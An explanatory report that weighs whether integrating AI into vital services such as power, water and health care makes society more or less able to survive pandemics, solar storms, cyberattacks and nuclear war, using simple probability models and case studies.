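# Whether integrating humans and AI makes society more or less able to survive a global catastrophe

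## What resilience and human-AI integration mean

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to human life or civilisation across the world. Resilience is a society's ability to keep its vital functions going through a shock, or to restore them afterwards. Vital functions are services such as food, water, power, medicine and communication. If one fails, many people soon die or society breaks down. Human-AI integration is the degree to which people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems provide these services together. It ranges from AI as a tool that a worker may ignore to a system in which neither can carry on without the other.

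People, firms and governments are handing more of this work to AI, which could strengthen or weaken resilience. AI can spot threats early, replace workers who are sick or dead, and keep knowledge accessible. But it also adds machinery that can fail, and people who stop doing a job tend to forget how to do it.

### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a global catastrophe that killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, but it came nowhere near ending the species. American law distinguishes such catastrophes from human extinction. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the definitions that Congress adopted in 2022: an "existential risk" is the potential for human extinction, while a "global catastrophic risk" concerns events big enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale.

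Other writers use "existential" more broadly, for any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three such outcomes: extinction; irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but have no realistic way of regaining influence over civilisation's direction. Evidence for one outcome is not evidence for the others. Human populations are scattered and live in very different circumstances, so anyone arguing that a catastrophe would cause extinction has to explain why none of them would adapt. Describing a very bad war or a failed communications network doesn't explain that.

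Most global catastrophes would therefore leave survivors, whose fate would depend on which services still work. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, basic needs for disaster planning include food, water, shelter, basic communication, sanitation and health services, and public safety. Electricity is not on that list, but this report counts it as a vital function because nearly everything on the list stops without it in a modern city.

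### Two kinds of resilience

"Resilience" can mean staying constant or persisting through change, and the two can conflict. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, by the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973), draws this distinction using a forest in eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on balsam fir, is very rare there for decades at a time. When a run of dry years coincides with mature fir, the insects escape their predators and kill fir over huge areas. This had happened six times since the early 1700s. The forest is far from constant, but it has remained the same kind of forest because the outbreaks thin out the fir, which would otherwise crowd out the spruce and birch, and the fir then grows back.

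Holling used "stability" for a system's ability to return quickly to its old state with little fluctuation, and "resilience" for its ability to absorb a disturbance while its basic relationships persist. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) later gave these concepts the names still used today. Engineering resilience is a system's resistance to disturbance and speed of return, while ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system.

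The same forest shows how people can gain one by giving up the other. In the 1950s and 1960s, Canadians sprayed the budworm with insecticide. This saved trees for the pulp and paper industry, which built more mills. But the spraying also left larger and larger areas of similar, partly protected foliage. That made both the forest and the economy that now relied on it vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before.

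A whole society can be in this position. The Hohokam farmed the Salt River valley, where Phoenix, Arizona, now stands. *The Cross-scale Interplay between Social and Biophysical Context* (Nelson, Kintigh and colleagues, 2010) describes more than 500 kilometres of canals watering perhaps 650 square kilometres of fields, the largest such network in North America before Columbus. Spring floods probably destroyed the weirs and headgates in most years, and the farmers routinely rebuilt them. This is engineering resilience, and it lasted for about a thousand years. The canal system also left a dense population (30,000 people, on some estimates) dependent on one valley and one main way of getting food. Between 1356 and 1384, when the need for food was at its peak, the river swung between very high and very low flows in a pattern it had not shown for over 500 years. By the mid-1400s, the Hohokam had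 disappeared from the valley's archaeological record.

Researchers disagree about how much the river contributed to the Hohokam decline. Some archaeologists think that flood damage was fairly easy to repair. Nelson and colleagues say only that the extreme flows could have contributed to a decline that had begun much earlier, when the regional trading network collapsed around 1070 and migrants crowded into the irrigated land. *Robustness, institutions, and large-scale change in social-ecological systems* (Anderies, 2006) uses a formal model to explore whether the success of the irrigation had made the Hohokam more vulnerable to rare climate shocks. Such a model can show that this mechanism is coherent, but not that it is what happened.

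The comparison with Zuni, in New Mexico, helps a little. For centuries farmers there relied on small fields fed by runoff and moved their villages every couple of decades or less. Rebuilding the villages took a lot of work, but people stayed in the region into historic times. Zuni farmers later moved into large towns and took up irrigation too, apparently without disaster, so canals alone did not make disaster inevitable. Nelson and colleagues draw a more general lesson, which they call a folk theorem, that a society can only move its vulnerability around, for instance from yearly droughts to once-a-century floods.

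*Ecological resilience* (2016), a short definition from the US Geological Survey, gives the example of a thriving city that slides into a poverty trap, and describes the moment of the slide as hard to predict. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) offers somewhat more hope of seeing such a change coming. It used eight centuries of annual records of building activity and climate in the American Southwest, and found a loss of resilience before four of five major transformations, although their dates were already known.

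Keeping a system steady can be worthwhile even if it narrows the range of internal conditions the system can survive, provided the regulation hardly ever fails. Holling compared the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive. It was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and only 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. Birds and mammals have still done extremely well.

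The same question arises for an AI system that balances a power grid from minute to minute. If the system works, outages become rarer and shorter, which increases the grid's engineering resilience. But an operator could learn very little from years of good outage statistics about how the grid would perform during a month without the AI.

### Three layers of defence

Integration can also affect whether a catastrophe happens at all. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience, in a narrower sense than the one above, stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. For an engineered virus, prevention means nobody releases it, response means health services contain the outbreak, and resilience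 means some people survive, perhaps in isolated places or with years of stored food, and eventually rebuild.

To cause extinction a hazard has to get through every layer, so its probability of doing so is a product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. Suppose that *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.05. Then *p*, the probability of extinction, is 0.001. Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, but the same absolute cut lowers *p* more when it is made to a smaller factor. Taking 0.04 off *c* lowers *p* only to 0.0008, while taking 0.04 off *e* lowers it to 0.0002. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor one can halve the most times. They expect diminishing returns within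 each layer, so a large enough budget should usually be split among all three.

The same product works for endpoints short of extinction if *e* is the probability that a vital function fails and stays failed. If AI improves detection and crisis management enough to halve both *c* and *g*, to 0.1 and 0.05, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 2% to 0.5%. But if people have also lost the skills to manage without AI, and *e* rises from 0.05 to 0.2, then *p* is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, the same as before. With any higher *e*, this society is more likely to lose the function for good, even though it meets a quarter as many global catastrophes. The numbers are invented, but this example shows why neither evidence that AI prevents disasters nor evidence that it erodes skills can settle the question alone.

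Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between the layers. That is a serious gap here, because integration affects all the layers at once. They do name growing specialisation and global interdependence as things that may gradually weaken the last layer. They also advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer, which applies almost unchanged to AI.

### Degrees of integration

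A practical way to tell how integrated a piece of work is would be to ask what happens if the AI disappears tomorrow.

Losing *optional assistance* changes little. A doctor who sometimes asks a chatbot for a second opinion goes back to asking a colleague. The work is slower or slightly worse, but the same people do it.

With *routine delegation*, the AI normally does the task and a person supervises, or takes over when something goes wrong. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that someone may remain formally "in the loop" while their practical ability to step in changes over time. It proposes a standard of "governable dependence", under which dependence is acceptable if people can observe it, it suits the role, and it preserves whatever human abilities the role still needs. It does not specify which abilities those are.

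*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) measures delegation with a dependency ratio, which in effect divides the AI's performance alone by the performance of the person and the AI together. If the AI would score 72 and the pair scores 80, the ratio is 0.9. The paper treats anything below 0.5 as human-dominant and 0.8 to 1.0 as AI-dominated; above 1, the pair is doing worse than the AI would alone. These cut-offs are rules of thumb for a simulation. The ratio is also limited as a measure of resilience because it leaves out how well the person would perform alone, which is most of what matters after a catastrophe. An expert who would score 75 unaided and a novice who would score 10 can both belong to a pair with a ratio of 0.9.

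When AI is built into infrastructure, individual users no longer choose whether to rely on it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, defines infrastructure integration as the physical and functional coupling of AI systems into critical infrastructure. One expert in the study described AI being used throughout the oil and gas chain, from exploration and refineries to transport and leak detection. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) notes that organisations can also embed general-purpose AI models in health care, law and logistics. A patient cannot opt out of the software that schedules the hospital's deliveries, and may not know that it exists. If the software disappears, the hospital needs a fallback, another way of performing the same function, that somebody has already prepared.

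In *mutual dependence*, people cannot keep some vital function going without AI, and the AI cannot keep running without people to supply its power, chips and repairs. At the extreme this becomes obligate dependence, where at least one partner can no longer survive without the other. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models one way this can happen, in which human capability falls past a threshold and the dependence becomes irreversible. Heavy delegation need not lead to this, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. So far, AI systems depend on people for nearly everything, far more than people depend on AI.

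These degrees apply to individual functions, so one society can show all of them at once, and a single function may move between them. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, argues that operators may need to switch between ways of sharing work with AI, or use several at once. AI may fail when events go beyond the assumptions built into its model, while people under stress make more errors of judgment and notice less, so neither is a dependable backup for the other unless someone has planned for it.

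Brain implants connect people closely to machines, but a close connection can involve very little dependence. Someone who moves a cursor with an implant, and could use a mouse instead, has optional assistance. Someone who can speak only through an implant depends on it completely, but society's water supply doesn't depend on it. Implants would matter for resilience if many of the people who run vital functions could no longer do their jobs without them. An ordinary dispatch program, though not connected to anyone's brain, is already a deeper form of integration if a region's ambulances can't operate without it.

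As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. That count is a poor guide to resilience because it includes every degree of integration, from students using chatbots to refinery operators. *Expert Assessment* is more relevant because it finds that AI is used in critical infrastructure across sectors essential for social and ecological stability, although this doesn't show that those sectors would stop without AI.

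### The question to be answered

For a given catastrophe, is a vital function more likely to survive or be restored with integration than without it? In symbols, integration helps a function *F* in a catastrophe *K* if

P(*F* survives or returns in time | *K*, with integration) > P(*F* survives or returns in time | *K*, without integration)

The meaning of "in time" depends on the function. Drinking water has to come back within days, while a society with full granaries can wait months for its next harvest. Both sides of the comparison are conditional on the catastrophe happening, so the comparison leaves out any effect AI has on how often catastrophes happen. That effect belongs in *c* and *g*, and a verdict on integration as a whole has to include it.

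"Without integration" here means a society that never integrated the function to the same degree, and so kept the staff, manuals and practice but went without whatever AI would have added. The phrase is easily misread as today's society with its AI suddenly switched off, but that comparison would measure how dependent people have become and make integration look bad almost by definition. Nobody can observe the same society with and without integration, so any answer has to rest on models, partial experiments and analogies. The answer will also vary with the catastrophe, since a pandemic can take away the workers and leave the machines running, while a severe solar storm can do the reverse.

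## Catastrophes that disable people, machines or both

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether a catastrophe takes away the people or the AI. Suppose that AI normally performs some vital function and that people are the fallback. Let *a* be the probability that the AI keeps working through the catastrophe, and *r* the probability that people can do the job unaided if it doesn't. The function survives if the AI survives, or if the AI fails and people take over:

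P(the function survives) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

Before integration, people did the job alone. Call their chance of managing it in the same catastrophe *r*₀. Integration helps only if *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *r*₀, which rearranges to

*r* > (*r*₀ − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the break-even, the least unaided ability that people must keep for integration to be worth having in that catastrophe. These values are illustrations, not estimates for any real system:

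| Chance that the AI survives (*a*) | Break-even *r* if *r*₀ = 0.95 | Break-even *r* if *r*₀ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | none (helps even if *r* = 0) |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.6 |

In the middle column, people were very reliable before integration. If the AI has a 0.9 chance of surviving, their unaided ability can fall from 0.95 to 0.5 before integration does any harm. If the AI has a 0.5 chance, their ability can fall only to 0.9. If the AI is certain to fail, any loss of ability leaves society worse off, and people who hand over a job tend to get worse at it. Integration is much easier to justify in the right-hand column, where people would often have failed anyway. In general, people's unaided ability can fall by up to *a*(1 − *r*₀)/(1 − *a*) before integration does harm, which is the odds that the AI survives multiplied by the chance that people alone would have failed.

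This assumes that the AI can do the job alone. Many jobs need both people and AI, and then the probabilities multiply. If the AI has a 0.9 chance of working and there is a 0.95 chance that enough people turn up, the function survives with probability 0.855, which is lower than the 0.95 for people alone. Integration can still improve the odds if it reduces the number of people the job needs. Suppose that in a severe epidemic a fully staffed plant has a 0.6 chance of finding enough operators, while a plant that needs a quarter as many has a 0.8 chance. With the same AI, the smaller crew succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.6 for the full crew without AI.

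### An extreme pandemic

An extreme pandemic ought to be the best case for integration, because it spares the machines. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research organisation Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), estimates how many vital workers the United States has and compares the protection they would need with what the country could quickly find. Vital workers are the fewest people who could keep society's basic functions going and who probably can't work from home. Against a virus as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza, ordinary disposable masks would not keep indoor workers safe, so most would need reusable or powered respirators.

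The central estimate was 27 million vital workers, who would need 33 million respirators in the first three months. Hospital, military and national stockpiles hold about 1.5 million. Collecting every suitable respirator from manufacturers, shops and private workplaces would raise the total to 7.1 million. These figures come from a simulation with very uncertain inputs, but even the low end of the estimated need (16 million) is above the high end of the estimated supply (12 million).

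A shortage of respirators may not cause a shortage of workers, since some people would go to work unprotected. The best evidence that many wouldn't comes from the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016. Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, largely because people feared infection, even though Ebola was far less widespread than COVID-19 later became. Some jobs are also vulnerable because few people can do them. One infection in a grid control room can put a whole shift in quarantine, and Mulhall and colleagues report that an energy company without a plan could run out of operators within weeks. Nuclear plants need refueling every 18 to 24 months, which takes hundreds of specialists working close together.

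*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how such absences could bring down a power grid. At first there are too few crews to repair storm damage, so small blackouts accumulate over several weeks. The mismatch between supply and demand then grows large enough that power stations shut down automatically, and they lack the staff to restart. The resulting blackout stops phones, the internet, water utilities, and oil and gas extraction. Without fuel and transport, spare parts for the grid don't arrive. Mulhall and colleagues add that infections rise in homes without water and power, leaving even fewer people able to work.

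The record so far is more reassuring than ALLFED's hypothetical scenario. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that no outbreak in the two decades before COVID-19 had a widespread effect on grid operations. In 2020, utilities protected their control rooms by isolating the staff, a fallback that needs no AI. National Grid, which serves the north-eastern United States, housed 200 workers at a secret location for a month and then replaced them with another 200. Slovenia's grid operator isolated teams of six for two weeks at a time. But COVID-19 was much milder than the virus in ALLFED's scenario, and workers may refuse to leave their families during a deadlier pandemic. In 1918, when illness disrupted the coal supply, New York City's shipments of anthracite fell by about 17%.

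AI probably couldn't replace most of the missing workers in 2026. ALLFED counts workers as vital only if they can't do their jobs from home. Most such jobs, like those of line crews, water-plant technicians and meat packers, require physical work that an AI system in a distant data centre can't do. Control-room operators are a partial exception, because they work mainly through screens and are kept on site partly for security.

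Robots would change this if they were good enough. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, neither thinks that today's humanoid robots are. Manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, but they have few practical uses. Lee blames the robots' bodies, because their hands lack a human's touch and precision and a prototype may need repairs after days of use. He also points to jobs such as climbing telephone poles, threading cable through crawl spaces and working in remote mines, where a robot that does 99% of the work still needs a person nearby. Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" are the bigger obstacle and expects faster progress. She thinks an AI population that could sustain itself without any people is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is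 50 years. They would largely agree, though, that AI could not sustain itself without people in a pandemic that begins next year.

They also agree that a halfway stage will come sooner, in which AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Some data centre operators tried a version of this with human experts in 2020. They sent in junior staff wearing helmet cameras while senior colleagues elsewhere talked them through repairs, though one large company ruled this out for its own sites (Fulton, 2020, *Freeze Time*). With AI in the senior role, a country could put healthy but untrained people to work in jobs where the specialists had died. That would help with *r*₀-type problems caused by missing expertise, but it wouldn't reduce the need for healthy people, or for respirators to keep them healthy.

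The AI also has to keep running. The experts Fulton interviewed thought that a typical data centre could meet its service targets for one month, perhaps two, without regular maintenance. It might still recover from a six-month disruption. Beyond that, they expected serious trouble, partly because maintenance teams would return to as much as five times their normal workload while every operator was trying to buy the same parts. These estimates assumed reduced staffing rather than none, and they predate today's huge AI data centres. Data Center Knowledge reported during the pandemic that no data centre yet ran "lights-out", meaning without people. A site also depends on people beyond its own staff. According to the Uptime Institute, an industry body, on-site technicians mostly monitor the equipment, while outside contractors do the major maintenance.

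AI chips fail often, but most of a data centre's machines might still run for months without repairs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 chips, and cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. Both figures come from training, where one broken chip can halt the whole run. A data centre that only answers requests can usually shut out a broken machine and carry on with less capacity. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that is the share of machines lost each month, and none are repaired, between 74 and 89% would still be running after six months.

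Software can do some of the recovery, but it can't replace a broken part. In Lablup's cluster, automatic restarts eventually got the job running again in 4 of 12 cases, while manual recovery succeeded 12.5% of the time. *SIGMA* (2025) describes highly automated fault recovery on another large cluster, where broken machines still had to wait for outside servicing.

Power and cooling are likely to fail first. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that rapid swings in AI's power use are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that some data centres have their own power plants, often in addition to a grid connection. But Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes growing doubts about how reliable fully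 off-grid data centres will be, and on-site gas turbines still need a supply of gas. American data centres also have about 35 gigawatts of backup diesel generation, according to an official cited in Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). These generators need fuel deliveries once their stored diesel runs out, and Mulhall and colleagues warn that operators without priority contracts may not get any.

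So *a* falls as the pandemic goes on. In the first weeks it could easily be 0.9, and AI that can do a job alone is then worth having even if nobody remembers how to do that job. After some months, most AI works only where people have kept the grid running. If they have a 0.6 chance of doing that, *a* can't be much above 0.6 for anything that runs on grid power, however good the hardware is. The case for integration is therefore strong for short outbreaks and for desk work, but much weaker for a long crisis in which the physical workforce collapses.

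### Solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks

An infrastructure-loss catastrophe disables electricity, industry or digital systems over a large part of the world. It leaves most people alive at first, but *a* is close to zero, so the break-even for *r* is close to *r*₀. AI could still have made the catastrophe less likely, but once it has happened, almost no AI survives to make up for lost skills.

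Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents to find out which places would best withstand various global catastrophes. They conclude that the more a society uses digital technology, especially in its infrastructure, the more vulnerable it is to infrastructure loss. Their clearest example is Ukraine, which went back to running its grid by hand after Russian cyberattacks disrupted the digital controls. They think newer grids are generally less likely to have this option. Similarly, smallholders who use little fertiliser or pesticide should be able to roughly maintain their yields, while Mulhall and colleagues cite estimates that yields of major crops would fall by 15 to 37% in the first year without industrial agriculture.

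The conclusion about digital societies is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Jehn and colleagues counted something as a resilience factor if even one document linked it to resilience, whether through data, a model or theory alone. Their ranking also complicates the conclusion, because the places they think would cope best with infrastructure loss, Australia and New Zealand, are thoroughly digital, though they are also remote, democratic and good at producing food. They acknowledge that a society needs advanced technology and industry to prevent a collapse, but that simpler technology makes it easier to live through one.

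The harm AI can do here is also limited. If a city's water pumps have no electricity, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system would have controlled them. With *r*₀ at 0.1, integration can take away at most 0.1. Dependence on AI does the most damage where the pumps, switches and vehicles still work and trained people could have run them. How often that is true depends on what caused the catastrophe.

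A solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines, which can destroy large transformers. Custom-built replacements take months or years. The most exposed places include Canada, Scandinavia, Russia, Britain and the United States, although a very large storm could reach further. Solar storms would also affect satellites everywhere. There should be some warning, and Jehn and colleagues note that operators can protect a grid by switching it off until the storm passes. Researchers disagree about how bad the worst storms would be. Their estimates range from a large but manageable disruption to the loss of 10 to 15% of the world economy. They disagree even more about frequency. Denkenberger and colleagues cite one estimate that a storm as big as the one that damaged telegraph lines in 1859 happens about once in 3,000 years, and another that it happens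 more than once a century. Most AI chips would probably survive, so AI could come back when the power did, provided people chose to supply data centres before hospitals and water pumps.

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which could cut off electricity across part of a continent. One component of the pulse resembles lightning and another a solar storm, so existing protection against those helps somewhat, but the very fast first component damages electronics directly. In the worst case that Denkenberger and colleagues consider, all unshielded electronics are lost. AI would then stay down after the power returned, until someone could bring in new chips. Many simpler machines would also fail, which lowers *r*₀ and again limits how much of the damage one can attribute to AI.

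Integration could do the most harm in a coordinated cyberattack, which can leave turbines, pipes and power lines intact while making their control systems unusable. People with manual controls and recent practice might then have a very good chance of keeping things running, so suppose that *r*₀ is 0.95. If integration has led the utility to remove the manual controls and let the experienced operators go, *r* might be 0.3. With *a* at zero, the function's chance of survival falls from 0.95 to 0.3. Better cyber defence, perhaps with AI's help, could justify this by making successful attacks much rarer, though AI might also be the attacker. It would not change the chance of surviving an attack that succeeds. Hardwired controls, which nobody can alter remotely, are one way to keep *r* high.

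Denkenberger and colleagues give two sets of annual probabilities for catastrophes that disable industry. For a near-total loss of global industry, the means are 0.3% and 0.09%, or about 14% and 4% over 50 years if the risk stayed constant. For the loss of a tenth of global industry, the means are 3% and 0.4% a year. These figures are mostly judgments, and they found no quantitative estimates for a coordinated cyberattack or a pandemic that halts industry. The probabilities are high enough that planners shouldn't ignore the cases where AI fails, but far too uncertain to show whether those cases outweigh the ones where AI would help, such as a pandemic that leaves infrastructure working.

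### Nuclear war

Nuclear war can disable both people and machines. Jehn and colleagues expect the heaviest direct damage in the nuclear-armed states, which include the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. They consider those states' allies to be at higher risk too. A large war might also include several electromagnetic pulses. Soot from burning cities could then block sunlight, cutting harvests and the output of solar panels. Frost could reach deep enough to damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude. An AI system that could plan rationing or redesign a water supply would be extremely useful after such a war, but the war would make it much less likely to be running.

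The formula is easy to misuse here, because *r* has to be the chance that people cope *in the cases where the AI has failed*. If a war destroys both the data centres and the workforce in half of all regions and neither in the rest, the AI and the people each survive in half the regions. Treating their survival as independent would put the share of regions that cope at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The correct share is 0.5, because wherever the AI is gone, the people who would have replaced it are gone too. The share would have been the same without AI, so integration has added nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event disables several supposedly independent components. Real wars would be less tidy, but any strike on a city tends to disable people and machines together.

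A food-producing country in the Southern Hemisphere, far from the fighting, might keep its people, its power stations and much of its harvest but still lose its AI, if the AI runs in foreign data centres or reaches the country through damaged cables. Jehn and colleagues use the term "globally critical infrastructure" for things a country relies on but can't repair because they lie beyond its borders, such as GPS satellites and the Panama Canal. Imported AI fits that description well. For such a country, *r*₀ is high and *a* is low. This is the worst combination for integration, and it arises in the places that would otherwise have the best chance of recovering.

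Even AI that runs on local machines would be hard to sustain for long. Chip factories depend on thousands of specialists, many of them in Taiwan, who know things about particular machines that aren't written in any manual. Lee suggests that if the industry's whole workforce vanished but its equipment and textbooks remained, restarting the factories could take decades. Cotra replies that AI might acquire this knowledge in advance, because automating the factories would be profitable, or work it out by experiment. As of 2026, a country cut off from its suppliers would have to rely on the chips it already had.

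### Implants and minds run on computers

A worker who can't do a job without a brain implant is available only if they are healthy and the implant works. If each has a probability of 0.9 and the two are independent, the worker is available with probability 0.81. The implant doesn't protect against viral infection, and it adds the risks of a dead battery, a bad software update or a lost connection. If a worker can do the job without the implant, how well they cope when it fails depends on how recently they have practised without it.

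Minds run on computers would change society's exposure to catastrophes far more. No such minds exist, but some people expect engineers to copy human minds into software one day. A digital person could not catch influenza or starve in a nuclear winter. A society that included digital people would be more likely to have someone left to do skilled desk work after a pandemic. It would also benefit because its members would not all react to the same shock in the same way.

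But digital people would need everything that AI needs now. The closest detailed analysis, by Cotra, is about AI systems rather than copied humans. Cotra thinks that today's systems clearly couldn't carry on if every person suddenly died. Just to stay on, AI systems would have to use robots to maintain their power supply, their chips and the buildings that house them. Cotra lists solar storms among the dangers they might have to anticipate. Until robots can do this maintenance, digital people would depend on biological people to keep them running.

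Infrastructure loss would therefore be far worse for a society that had moved most of its members onto computers. Losing a data centre would disable the people who were supposed to cope with the loss, whereas today it takes away a tool they use. They might not be dead, since someone could restart them from an intact copy, but that would require a person outside the machines with electricity and a working computer.

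## How AI can help detect, contain and manage a catastrophe

AI is most useful early in a catastrophe, while the damage is still local and the AI is still running. Suppose infections with a new virus double every three days. If AI helps health services discover the virus nine days earlier, they face an eighth as many cases. In the product *c* × *g* × *e*, earlier detection lowers *g*, the chance that a catastrophe becomes global. AI can also lower *c*, the chance that it happens at all, for instance by finding a dangerous software flaw before an attacker does.

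Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review such benefits in the second International AI Safety Report, on which more than 100 experts advised. In cyber defence, AI can detect unusual network activity, recognise malicious software and find unknown flaws so that developers can fix them. Against biological threats, it may help with early detection and containment, and speed up research on treatments. It could also keep government services going when staff are overwhelmed. They describe AI stopping a real threat only in cyber defence, where Google's Big Sleep agent, which looks for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. The other two benefits are based on research into what AI could do.

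### Warning

Sensors, clinics and satellites produce far more data than people can read, and AI can go through all of it. Some of the best evidence that this helps comes from flood forecasting. Forecasters normally tune a flood model to a river using years of measurements from a gauge, but most rivers have no gauge. Grey Nearing and colleagues trained one AI model on data from thousands of gauges and tested it on rivers whose measurements they had held back. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), they reported that its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead, which is long enough to evacuate a town, were about as reliable as or better than a leading global system's same-day estimates.

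AI is well suited to predicting floods because it can learn from many past floods on thousands of rivers. There have been far fewer pandemics to learn from, so success with floods is only weak evidence that AI would detect the next pandemic.

Sometimes the warning already exists, but the people in charge don't act on it. Herndon and Szuhaj (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Resilience*, discuss the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA's leaders failed to deal properly with information about faulty seals. They suggest that AI could search engineering reports and maintenance records for weak signals, and deliberately give extra weight to minority opinions that groups tend to neglect. The idea is sensible, but they don't report a trial of it. They also say that NASA's leaders dismissed the dissenters as detractors, and better detection wouldn't have helped much if those leaders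 had dismissed the AI's warning too.

### Judging what an alarm means

Most alarms about rare disasters are false, even when the detector is good. Suppose that a dangerous outbreak begins in one week out of 1,000, or about once in 20 years. A monitoring system raises the alarm in 90% of those weeks, but also in 1% of ordinary weeks. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

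Officials who close airports at every alarm would be wrong eleven times out of twelve, and would soon start ignoring the alarms. If AI could check each alarm against hospital notes and laboratory results, and reject nine in ten of the false ones without losing any real ones, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 47%. So a second, independent check can be more useful than a more sensitive detector, which at best would raise the detection rate from 90% to 100%.

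Officials also need to know what is likely to happen next. The best evidence on whether AI can judge that comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests between AI systems ("bots") and people. In spring 2026, it compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

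The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. The best individuals are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer.

Other tests have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. AI systems took the top two places when it ended in September. Even if AI were only as accurate as people, it would be a big advantage in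 a crisis because it can revise hundreds of forecasts every hour, which is more than ten professionals could do.

None of this shows that AI can forecast rare disasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what one can conclude. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. The spring questions had answers within months, and a typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Some were about pandemics or nuclear risks, but a few months is rarely long enough to tell whether a forecaster judged such risks well.

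Suppose a contest has 99 questions, each about a different disaster that has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly answers 1% every time, while another answers 0.1%. There is about a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that none of the disasters happens, and then the second forecaster wins despite having understated every risk tenfold. Forecasters who are complacent about disasters could therefore keep winning contests for years. Metaculus even reminds its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That is good advice for most questions but risky in a system meant to warn of catastrophe. None of those bots made the top ten in spring, and the winners may have used other instructions. Contests can reward complacency in professional forecasters too, so this is a reason to doubt anyone's skill at forecasting catastrophes, rather than a reason to prefer people to AI.

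### Sharing out supplies and coordinating the response

A real alarm usually leads to a shortage of something. In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists without enough COVID-19 tests for everyone who arrived. The government used an AI system called Eva to decide whom to test, based on travellers' origin, age and sex. Eva adjusted its choices as results came in, and reserved some tests for types of traveller with little recent data. In *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*, published in 2021, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. Few governments would test at random, but Eva also found an estimated 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as choosing travellers by their home countries' epidemic statistics would have.

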